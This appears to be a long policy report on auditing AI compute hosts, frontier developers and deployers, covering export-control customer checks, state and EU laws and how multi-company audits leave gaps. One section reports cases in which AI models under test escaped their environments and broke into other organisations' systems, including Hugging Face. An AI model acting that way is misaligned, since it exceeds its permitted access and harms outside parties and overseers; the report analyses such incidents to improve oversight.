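| Question for the host | Records to examine | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the direct customers, and who owns them? | Account files, company registers, details of whoever pays | A front company that pays from its own account |
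| Whom do the resellers serve, and with how many chips? | Resellers' customer files and allocation logs | Names that a reseller invented |
| How much could covered customers use on the busiest day? | Daily assignment logs for every site | Use through an internal or borrowed account |
| Do the sites work together? | Network plans, job-assignment software, tenants' logins | Connections that a tenant built for itself |
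| Which customers has the host refused or cut off, and why? | Rejected applications and closed accounts | Customers who applied under another name |

The auditor should repeat the ownership checks for a sample of customers, weighted towards resellers and large new accounts, instead of just confirming that each file contains a completed form. The question about refusals takes little effort to ask and is quite revealing, because a host with thousands of customers that has never turned one away has either been lucky in who applied or isn't screening them properly.

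### Secrecy and false owners

A host may reply that its contracts require it to keep its customers' identities confidential. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that hosts may have to amend those contracts. A host may also have a commercial reason to keep its customer list from its supplier. For instance, a competitor of CoreWeave might hesitate to tell Nvidia who its best customers are, because Nvidia has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity.

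An independent auditor could read the full list in confidence and tell the supplier only how many covered customers there are, how much TPP they can use and how well the host checked them. The rule's note refers to information about the host's checks, including their findings on ownership, which doesn't necessarily require handing over every name. It isn't clear whether BIS would accept a summary. Either way, the auditor doesn't need to see what the customers are working on, so a hospital that rents chips to analyse scans would have to reveal who owns it but not who its patients are.

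That answer fails where the law depends on what a customer does. Billing records don't show whether our Malaysian start-up sells its model in Shanghai. The same problem affects the rule's one notable exemption, which covers computing power used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", meaning one that ranks or suggests products and content for shoppers or viewers. The exemption requires a report to BIS and doesn't cover a system that generates new content. A tenant could run a real recommender by day and train a chatbot at night, and the pattern of use might not reveal this because both involve training. The host has to rely on its customers' declarations for these questions, and an auditor can check only a few of those declarations against the customers' own contracts.

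Customers can also lie about who owns them. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that banks generally have to identify everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer, and one person who runs it. Five associates who each own 20 per cent would all stay off the list of owners. Under a proposal from November 2026, banks could take ownership information from third parties if the customer certifies it as accurate, but this doesn't help when the customer is lying.

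BIS expects hosts to check for any ownership or control from a restricted country, so a company should not be able to escape the check by splitting its shares among five owners. But hosts will also find harmless holdings, such as a Chinese fund's 2 per cent stake in a French company. Such a stake belongs in the file, but it does not by itself give the French company a Chinese headquarters or parent. Control is harder to judge than ownership, because a lender or a founder's relative can direct a company without owning any of it.

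Here too, payments are more useful to an auditor than the share register. Renting 300 chips costs about $6.6 million a year, assuming a price of $2.50 per chip-hour. If a start-up with six employees and no product is paying that, the auditor should find out where it got the money. A well-funded front company with a plausible business would pass this test, and the host would probably be unable to expose it.

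### Work that moves to another host or to the United States

A Chinese-owned company could rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected hosts. Each host would count 11,082,400 TPP and need no licence under the new section, but the company would have 2,100 chips totalling 33 million TPP. No audit of a single host would reveal this.

Splitting the training of one large model across distant sites slows it, because the chips constantly exchange results. But a company can easily divide up smaller experiments, or the running of a finished model for its users. If the tenant connected the three sites with its own software, they might count as digitally linked, and the hosts might not know. An auditor at one host can look for large, regular transfers of data to another host, which would be a reason to ask the tenant about its other suppliers. Heim and colleagues see a similar risk between countries,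 and say that their scheme depends on many governments adopting it, because otherwise AI work could move to places with weaker oversight.

Companies can also rent chips located in the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports, and transfers within foreign countries. According to the longer National Law Review article, a chip installed in an American data centre has not been exported, so the section does not cover renting its computing power. If our host had its 2,000 chips in Texas, the same customers could do the same work without the new licence.

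There is a reasonable case for starting with hosts abroad, because American investigators can demand records from a host in Texas much more easily than from one in Malaysia. But they can't obtain records that a host never made. Heim and colleagues proposed that hosts also record and check domestic customers, at least those using enough computing power to build the most advanced models.

An audit can cover sites that the rule doesn't, and it should include every site from which the host can serve the same customer. If a host moves a Chinese-owned tenant from Malaysia to Texas, an auditor who covers only the foreign sites will see the tenant leave and may record an improvement, even though the host still serves it.

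### Whether BIS may regulate a service

The legal objection is that export law controls items, while renting out a computer is a service. WilmerHale reports that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated supplying chips to hosts that train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. A red flag is a reason to investigate, but it does not ban large rentals in general.

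BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its statutory powers to remote access. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing physical controls did not apply to access through the cloud. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. A bill still pending when a Congress ends has to start again in the next one. WilmerHale consider it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule without the act.

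The rule's authorship was also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This is politically interesting but has little bearing on whether the statute permits the rule.

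In the rule's defence, the licence applies to chips, which are physical items. American export law already restricts sending an item to someone who will put it to a forbidden use, and section 744.24 adds large-scale rental to covered companies to those uses. This defence seems strongest when a seller is about to ship new servers. It is weaker when a host with machines already installed accepts a new tenant, because only the tenant's data moves and BIS has to call the change of use a transfer.

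China objects on different grounds. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States is applying its law to dealings in other countries. The ministry promised measures in response. If those measures barred Chinese companies from answering hosts' questions about ownership, even a willing host might be unable to satisfy its supplier.

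BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Much of the early published criticism comes from law firms, whose clients will have to comply, so it is well informed about the rule's ambiguities but covers less of how much illicit use the rule might prevent. Comments could usefully settle whether separate customers share one threshold and what evidence from a host is sufficient.

Meanwhile, a supplier can make an audit a condition of sale, as Nvidia did with its revenue limit, whether or not BIS has authority over services. If a court narrowed the rule, a clause in which the host only promises to obey American export law would lose much of its value, but a clause that gives an auditor access to customer files, resellers' allocation records and daily logs from every site would still be enforceable.

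## Is auditing the developer enough, or should deployers be covered?

A host's records might show that a tenant trained a model, but not whether the model behaves safely or what other companies have built on it. An audit that covers those questions should start with the developer, because a fault in a model reaches every product that uses it. It should also cover deployers that have changed the model or use it where mistakes do serious harm.

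### The case for starting with the developer

Brundage and colleagues would start with developers because developers control a model's capabilities and basic behavior. Suppose a model reveals private account details whenever a request contains a certain odd phrase, and a bank, an airline and 5,000 other companies have built chatbots on it. If the developer's auditor finds the fault, one repair can protect them all. The bank's auditor might try 1,000 questions, never hit on the phrase, and pass the chatbot.

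The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did little harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. This is a fair test of whether the list is complete, but it doesn't show that the developer was the best company to audit in each case.

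The proposal covers only "frontier" developers, meaning those whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the most capable ones. It also focuses on models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay under the developer's control. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't fix those copies, so the argument that one fix helps everybody is much weaker for published models.

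The proposal excludes companies that only deploy models, but a company that gives a model significant new tools can count as a developer. A bank that connected a model to its payment system might qualify. The paper makes a good case for starting with developers, but it gives little support for auditing only them, since it also calls for assessments of particular deployments.

### Auditing the whole company, including its chips

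An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor might test the best-known product and miss a riskier version that only staff or one customer can use. The company might loosen a filter after the test. Parts that are safe separately might be unsafe when combined. Or the public service might be secure while the machines that store the model's weights are not.

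They therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters partly because someone who gets into the machines may be able to steal or alter a model. Inspecting it can also reveal work the auditor hasn't heard about, such as a large unannounced training run. A developer that can't account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities, or may be hiding some of them.

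An auditor can add up a developer's chip-hours in the same way as a host's. Suppose a developer has 20,000 H200 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. The developer records 26 million for training its main model, 10 million for serving customers and 4 million for research, which leaves 3.2 million unexplained. Chips break down and sit idle, which may explain the gap. But if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed during those hours, they did about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than enough to retrain an existing model for a new purpose.

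How far an auditor could investigate the gap depends on the depth of the audit. The paper describes four levels of depth and gives forecasts, made in January 2026, of when each would be feasible.

| Level | Evidence about computing power | What could stay hidden | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems and training runs | Already |
| 2 | Records of how the company allocated its chips, and samples of training logs | Undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
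| 3 | Detailed accounts with cryptographic proof of what ran | Sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, tests on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections | Very little, if it works as intended | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At both levels the auditor largely assumes that the company isn't lying. The two upper levels depend on research that still needs funding, so their target dates are largely aspirational. In the meantime, an auditor can at least compare the developer's figures with its hosts' invoices.

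Even the deepest of these audits focuses on one company. For example, a developer may install a customised model in a customer's own data centre. The developer's auditor can examine the model and the contract, but the customer decides who uses the model and what to connect it to.

### When the fault lies between companies

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, object that most audits examine either a model by itself or a finished product from the outside. Both can miss how one component's output changes the next component's behavior. Neumann and Singh call this a cascade and analyze it both by component and by stakeholder.

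In one example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies all of this as a mental-health crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to a freely available model, which writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's ordinary stress leads to a formal report.

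The component cascade is the way these parts alter each other's results. Suppose the crisis service has a normal setting and a cautious one, which reacts to milder signs, and that the chatbot can send it either the new message alone or the old ones as well. These invented figures show the false alarms per 1,000 messages:

| | Normal setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| New message only | 5 | 15 |
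| Old messages added | 10 | 60 |

An auditor who tested each change separately would find that the old messages add 5 false alarms and the cautious setting adds 10. Adding both increases to the baseline predicts a total of 20, but the actual total is 60. The extra 40 come from the combination, so no test of a single component would reveal them.

The stakeholder cascade concerns who controls each part and who can see it. Suppose the employer runs the database, a second company runs the crisis service, and a third trained the model. The second company switches to the cautious setting without telling anyone. In its own tests, which use single messages, false alarms rise only from 5 to 15. The employer sees them jump from 10 to 60, though it has changed nothing. An audit of the model's developer would find no fault, and an audit of the chatbot might attribute the problem to the model, since that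 is the part the employee interacts with. To find the cause, somebody has to run the employer's old messages through the crisis service in both settings.

Neumann and Singh don't measure how often such faults occur, and most of the auditing methods they suggest are topics for research. An auditor can't test every combination of components. Ten components that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and AI agents, which choose their own tools as they work, create more. The auditor has to concentrate on the combinations that people actually use. The deployer is usually the company that knows which those are, which is a good practical reason to include it in the audit.

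Brundage and colleagues also warn that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, and they use this point to extend an audit from the model to the company. Neumann and Singh use it to extend the audit to the other companies that the company interacts with. The reasoning gives no reason to treat interactions between companies as less important than those within one. They are harder to inspect, because the auditor needs permission from more than one company.

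### Tests that reached outside companies

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. That year, OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which models went beyond the intended environment.

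In one of OpenAI's cases, in July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models and data more than it rents out chips. OpenAI was the developer, and Hugging Face was the affected host.

Developers sometimes hire outside firms to build or run tests, so an evaluation contractor can be a third party in such a case. Suppose a contractor sets up a test network, and the contractor and the developer each assume that the other has closed the network's internet connection. The model gets out through it and enters an unrelated host. The table shows which audits could have revealed the open connection beforehand.

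| What the audit covers | Would it reveal the open connection? |
|---|---|
| The model alone | No, though it could show that the model is able to break into systems |
| The developer's public products | No, because the model under test isn't one of them |
| The whole developer | Yes if its own staff run the network, otherwise only if the auditor may inspect the contractor's |
| The contractor | Probably, if the auditor checks the network as well as the test results |
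| The affected host | No, though it could find weaknesses that made the break-in easier |

The example is simplified, but a faulty set-up is a realistic cause. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's first three breaches occurred during misconfigured evaluations. A company-wide audit is most likely to catch this kind of fault, if the developer's contract lets the auditor inspect tests run on the contractor's machines. The auditor should ask who is responsible for closing the connection and who checks it before each test.

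Covering deployers would not have helped, since the danger arose before any deployer was involved. No one could have known which host to audit either, because almost any organisation on the internet might have been affected. These incidents support auditing the developer first, as long as the audit includes its internal tests and the contractors who run them.

### Whom the American rules cover

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the clearest audit duty. The governor signed it in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins describe it as the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. From January 2028, the duty applies to any company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier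 AI Governance* (2026) estimates that only a handful of companies currently qualify.

A bank with $50 billion in revenue is outside the act if it only uses other companies' models. If it lightly retrains one, it is probably still outside, because it hasn't used that much computing power itself. (The threshold counts the original training run as well as later changes, which leaves some room for argument.)

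The auditor must have technical expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. In the audit report, the auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls, including how its contractors carry them out, so an auditor would have grounds to ask about a test contractor. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report.

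The Illinois act is less helpful on small break-ins. Its definition of "deploy" excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to evaluate a model, so giving a contractor an unreleased model to test doesn't trigger the transparency report that a launch would. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the term generally means death, injury or damage above $1 billion. A break-in that hurt nobody and cost $5 million would probably not count, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. An auditor could still examine the break-in, because the developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use.

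The larger weakness is the standard the auditor applies. The act requires each developer to write its own safety framework, covering ten topics. The auditor checks mainly whether the developer followed that framework, which is easy to do if its commitments are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

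These scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. But an Illinois auditor will work from the same kind of document. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could write much stronger frameworks now. A useful audit report would list the parts of the framework that are too vague to test, even if the developer has complied with every word.

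California and New York have similar laws that don't require an audit. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in both, so none of the three laws covers a company that only deploys models. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, also placed duties on deployers if they used AI for important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance or education.

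In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the latter as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes. According to a California State Assembly summary, a 2025 version of AB 1405 applied only to audits that another state law required. If the final law kept that limit, registration will improve the quality of compulsory audits but will not make any more audits compulsory. The 2025 version also defined an auditor as someone who assesses an AI "system or model", which does not easily cover an audit of a whole company.

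The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all three. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which would cover the test incidents. But each company must find its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no single testing method.

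The accord's wording, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), concerns companies "training and deploying frontier models". The natural reading excludes a bank that trains no models. Nvidia signed the accord, but the commitments are about models and would not require Nvidia's auditor to check where its chips have gone.

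### How Europe divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to every company that handles a high-risk AI system. These systems include AI used to choose job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan, and AI that is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, has the heaviest duties. It must manage the risks, document the system and have it assessed before sale, though it may assess many systems itself.

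Articles 23 to 27 deal with everyone else:

- An importer must check that the provider has completed the assessment and the paperwork (Article 23).
- A distributor must check that the system carries the required mark and comes with its documents (Article 24).
- Any company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties (Article 25).
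- A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26).
- Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must assess the effect on people's rights before first use (Article 27).

None of these articles applies yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The act's separate duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power that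 went into the original, an amount few banks would come close to using.

Article 25 is the most useful part for planning an audit because it assigns responsibility based on what a company does to the system, regardless of what the company calls itself. If the employer in the chatbot example began using the crisis reports to evaluate its staff, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even if it had never trained a model. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access each will give. This requirement addresses the problem Neumann and Singh describe, at least on paper.

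Importers and distributors mostly check documents. Deployers have no duty to hire an independent auditor, so their logs could contain good evidence that nobody outside the company reads.

| Rule | Does it bind developers? | Does it bind companies that only deploy? | Is an independent audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
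| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | They regulate the assessors | They regulate the assessors | No new duty apparent |
| White House accord | The six that signed | No | Promised, but not enforceable |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, mainly for high-risk uses | Only for some high-risk systems, before sale |

### Which deployers to audit

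A bank might use an already audited model to run a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. The chatbot's mistakes would do little harm, and an auditor would learn little from the bank that the developer's audit hadn't covered. Any one of four changes would make the bank worth auditing.

If the bank retrains the model on its own letters to customers, the new version will differ somewhat from the one the developer's auditor tested. Retraining can accidentally weaken a safeguard. The bank's auditor should repeat the developer's main safety tests on the new version and compare the results, which takes far less work than auditing it from scratch.

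If the bank lets the chatbot move money, the same error costs more. Suppose the chatbot handles 50,000 requests a day and misunderstands one in 10,000. If it can only answer questions, five customers a day get a wrong answer, but if it can make transfers, five payments a day may go to the wrong place. If those payments average $400, the bank may be unable to recover $2,000 a day. The auditor should check which actions the chatbot can take without a person's approval, whether the bank can reverse them, and whether the chatbot has more access than its job requires.

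The strongest of the four reasons to cover deployers is that some of them remove safeguards. This can be legitimate, as when a security company needs a model to discuss how attacks work. But the model may have passed the developer's audit partly because of a filter that the customer has since switched off. A developer can record which customers are allowed to remove safeguards, which gives an auditor a short list to start from. The list won't include anyone who downloaded published weights and removed the safeguards privately.

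The last reason to cover deployers is that harm can depend on how a model is used. A bank can do serious harm by using a model to decide who gets a loan, even if the model is unmodified and has all its safeguards. The developer's auditor may have tested whether the model helps people build weapons but not whether it treats two applicants with the same income alike. Only the bank has the applications, the decisions and the complaints. An auditor of the bank can compare outcomes for similar applicants and check whether the staff who are supposed to review the model's recommendations ever overrule them.

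Size could matter within each of these groups. A corner shop that gives a chatbot access to its stock list has technically granted it a tool, but the worst result may be a mistaken order. A sensible threshold would combine the number of people affected with the harm that one error could do, so that a small clinic using AI to set drug doses would still be included. Auditing a few deployers below the threshold at random would help show whether it is set at the right level.

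The cost of including these deployers is manageable if their auditors don't repeat the developer's audit. The work divides fairly clearly, though how far one auditor can rely on another's work is a separate problem. The developer's auditor covers what the model can do and how the developer secures it, while the deployer's auditor covers what the deployer changed, what it connected and what happened to the people affected. Both should test at least some of the combinations in actual use, because a fault like the one in the mental-health chatbot would appear there.

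### Why an audit shouldn't extend to every end user

Some end users use AI to commit fraud or plan attacks. There are far too many users to audit each one, though doing so would in principle cover all such misuse. If a model has 100 million users, spending five minutes on each would take 8.3 million hours, or about 4,700 people working full time for a year, and most of the findings would be out of date by the end.

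Software could do the work faster, but when offences are rare, most of the users it flags will be innocent. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100 million users are doing something seriously harmful, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 offenders and almost a million innocent people. Only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be guilty, and an auditor would have to read many private conversations to find out which.

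Those conversations include medical worries, legal problems and drafts of resignation letters. People who expect an auditor to read them may stop asking for help, or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where nobody is watching for misuse. An ordinary audit also suits end users poorly, because a private person has no published standard to meet and keeps few records beyond the conversation.

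An audit can cover misuse by checking the companies that already handle it. The auditor can send the developer's filters a set of invented harmful requests and count how many get through. The auditor can also review a sample of the accounts the company has flagged, with names removed, to see whether staff investigated, how long they took and whether the same person opened another account. When a company rents large amounts of computing power, it is better to examine the host's checks on its customers than anyone's conversations.

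## How can audits of separate companies be joined without gaps?

The auditor of a bank's chatbot may rely on another auditor's report about the model, and the auditor of a host may rely on another's report about the building. Even if every report is accurate, a check can be missed because each auditor thought it was somebody else's job. To prevent such gaps, one auditor has to list every check that the overall claim depends on and find out who made it. Accountants and the US defence department have developed three ways of dividing this work, and each has weaknesses that matter for audits of computing power.

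### Including a subcontractor or carving it out

When a company runs a service for others, such as payroll or data storage, its clients often ask for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. For the report, an outside accountant examines the company's controls, the procedures it uses to prevent and catch errors, and gives an opinion on them. Cloud companies commonly provide a version called SOC 2, which deals mainly with security.

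Many service companies subcontract part of their work. A host, for example, might hire a screening firm to find out who owns each new customer. The host's managers can then choose between two methods for the SOC 2 report, according to a comparison published by the Department of Labor (2022).

Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the subcontractor's relevant controls as well as the host's, and the opinion covers both. The audit firm Linford & Co explains that this requires a separate statement from the subcontractor's managers, an extra letter confirming what they have told the auditor, tests of the subcontractor's controls and changes to every section of the report. The method is expensive and needs the subcontractor's cooperation. A screening firm with 500 clients, for example, is unlikely to agree to 500 such examinations.

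Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves out the subcontractor's controls. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the report must still describe what the subcontractor does and which controls the host expects it to have. With either method, the report also lists controls that the clients must run, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. For instance, a client might have to remove the logins of staff who leave. Anyone who reads only the auditor's opinion will miss these lists.

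Suppose the screening firm buys its ownership records from a data supplier, and both the host and the screening firm use the carve-out method.

| Company | What its auditor tested | What its report leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Staff send every new customer's name to the screening firm | The screening firm identifies the customer's ultimate parent |
| Screening firm | Staff look up every name in the supplier's records | The data supplier's records show every parent company |
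| Data supplier | Its records match the public company registers | Clients investigate parents in countries whose registers are closed |

The host, the screening firm and the data supplier all receive clean audit opinions, but no auditor has tested whether anyone traces a customer's parent company in a country with a closed register. The screening firm relies on the data supplier to know about such a parent, and the data supplier relies on the screening firm to investigate. The host may never see the data supplier's report, because the two have no contract.

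The audit firm Schellman advises a company to read its subcontractor's report for the auditor's opinion, any failures the auditor noted and the controls left to clients. The company should then ask whether it is running those controls itself. An auditor can repeat this at every link and write down who tested each control. In our example, the auditor would find that nobody had tested the tracing of parent companies behind closed registers. The host's auditor could then test that control on ten customers, which costs far less than including both subcontractors in the audit. The auditor also needs to check that the reports cover the same dates. If the host's report covers the whole of 2027 but the screening firm's ends in September, nobody has tested the screening for the last three months of the year.

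The Department of Labor's comparison also describes a stricter kind of examination, in which managers are responsible for every control in their company's cybersecurity programme, including those that a third party runs. This kind of examination is a better model for a claim about who uses a host's chips, because the host can't narrow the claim by outsourcing part of the work.

### One auditor in charge of the others

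A multinational's yearly accounts combine those of subsidiaries in many countries, and different firms may audit different subsidiaries. Under *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), one lead auditor is responsible for the opinion on the combined accounts.

The lead auditor decides which parts of the group, called components, need audit work, and may ask local auditors to do some of it. The lead auditor must confirm that these auditors will cooperate, are competent and independent, and have enough time. The local auditors then report errors, suspected fraud, breaches of the law and weak controls. If their work isn't adequate, the lead auditor has to arrange more. The final report normally doesn't mention the local auditors, so the lead auditor can't use it to pass responsibility to them.

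Two of the lead auditor's other duties would help with counting chips. The lead auditor must check that the group's accounts include every subsidiary they should, and that they use the same figures the local auditors examined. For a host, this would mean checking that the list includes every site and that the final report uses the chip count tested at each one.

The standard also addresses aggregation risk, the risk that small errors add up to a large one. Suppose a host has five sites and the lead auditor would accept 50 unexplained chips in total. If every local auditor ignores gaps of up to 50, 250 chips could disappear unreported. The standard therefore requires a lower limit for each component than for the whole group. A limit of ten chips per site would keep the total within 50.

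This supervision costs money, especially when local records need translating. The IAASB acknowledges that an audit firm's financial priorities may limit which components it examines. It says the lead auditor must still get enough evidence, which means finding the money to do so.

The method fails when a local auditor misses something and the lead auditor doesn't notice. The Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America said that a document showing nearly €4 billion in a Cayman Islands subsidiary's account was forged. Different firms had audited the subsidiary and the group. Accounting Today's *IAASB releases revised standard for group audits* reports that the IAASB's chair said regulators had identified group audits as needing attention.

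Under the revised standard, the lead auditor does more of the risk assessment. Commenting on the draft, the accounting firm PwC pointed out that local auditors' own assessments had helped auditors avoid missing risks at individual components. The concern is reasonable, because a lead auditor in London might not recognise that two Malaysian resellers belong to the same family.

The larger difficulty is that a host can't order an independent reseller to open its books, as a parent company can with its subsidiaries. The standard addresses a similar problem, which arises when a group owns only a minority share of a company. The lead auditor can then look for a right of access in the investment agreement, or make do with published accounts and whatever the group already knows. An audit of separate companies therefore needs contracts that require each company to open its books.

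### Passing the requirement down the chain

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, uses contracts this way to protect sensitive but unclassified information that contractors hold. The rules, in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), apply to contractors and to subcontractors at every tier that handle the information. The main contractor must pass the requirements to its subcontractors, who pass them to theirs.

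An audit's scope therefore depends on where protected information goes. It covers a five-person workshop that receives a protected drawing, but may not cover a large supplier that receives no protected information. It also covers any computer that isn't isolated from the machines holding the most sensitive protected information, even if the drawing isn't on that computer.

A company that lacks the required status can't win the contract. Level 1 has 15 security requirements, and companies assess themselves. Level 2 has 110, and the contract determines whether a company assesses itself or hires an authorised outside assessor. Level 3 adds 24 more, which government assessors check. A similar scheme for computing power would require every company that controls access to advanced chips to check its customers, and to pass the same duty to any customer that rents the chips out again. This would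 cover our compute reseller regardless of its size.

Small firms struggle with the cost. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of SmartCert, which has five employees, told Congress it would pay just under $200,000 to prepare for a CMMC Level 2 assessment, hire the assessor and fix any faults, or nearly $40,000 per employee. Assessors are also scarce. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, but only 92 assessment firms were authorised in December 2025. If each contractor needs an assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 a year, or more than one every working day.

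The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its CMMC programme on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to make outside assessments much more common, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Self-assessments and the underlying security duties remain. In a survey that summer, 76.6 per cent of subcontractors said their main contractor had told them nothing about the pause, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin, which ran the survey, works in CMMC assessment and has an interest in the programme, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate this figure.

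Witnesses at the same congressional hearing complained that the department often fails to mark clearly which information needs protection. Companies then protect everything, and some specialists, such as firms that heat-treat metal parts, may be unable to take the work. It should be easier to tell which chips an audit covers, because a model number shows how powerful a chip is and a serial number identifies the individual chip.

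A company that assesses its own security can report it inaccurately. In November 2026 the contractor ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations about their cybersecurity. According to the Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government accused them of submitting inaccurate assessments and of storing protected documents with an outside cloud provider for about 20 months without making sure that it met the security requirements. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but an auditor who had asked where the documents were stored could have found the gap.

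### Whether joint audits of AI work

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, or how a system works with its surroundings. An auditor who tests each part separately can miss faults in these interactions, as the mental-health chatbot showed. In November 2024 the researchers searched six databases and added some documents from their own collections. They screened 4,259 documents in all and kept 58.

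Of the 58 documents, 38 (65.5 per cent) describe "joint auditing", which means that people in several roles share the oversight. These people may all work for the same organisation, so the term doesn't necessarily mean the cooperation between auditors that computing power needs. One document describes a radiologist and a data scientist reviewing together every case that an AI system got wrong. In 15 documents (25.9 per cent), outside vendors help to supply the audit trail but don't lead the audit.

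Neither figure shows that joint audits find more faults. Davis and colleagues described what the audits were for but did not judge whether they succeeded. A separate 65.5 per cent of the documents only propose an approach or concept, so most of the methods had no results to judge. Because the figures describe published documents, they also can't show how often companies cooperate.

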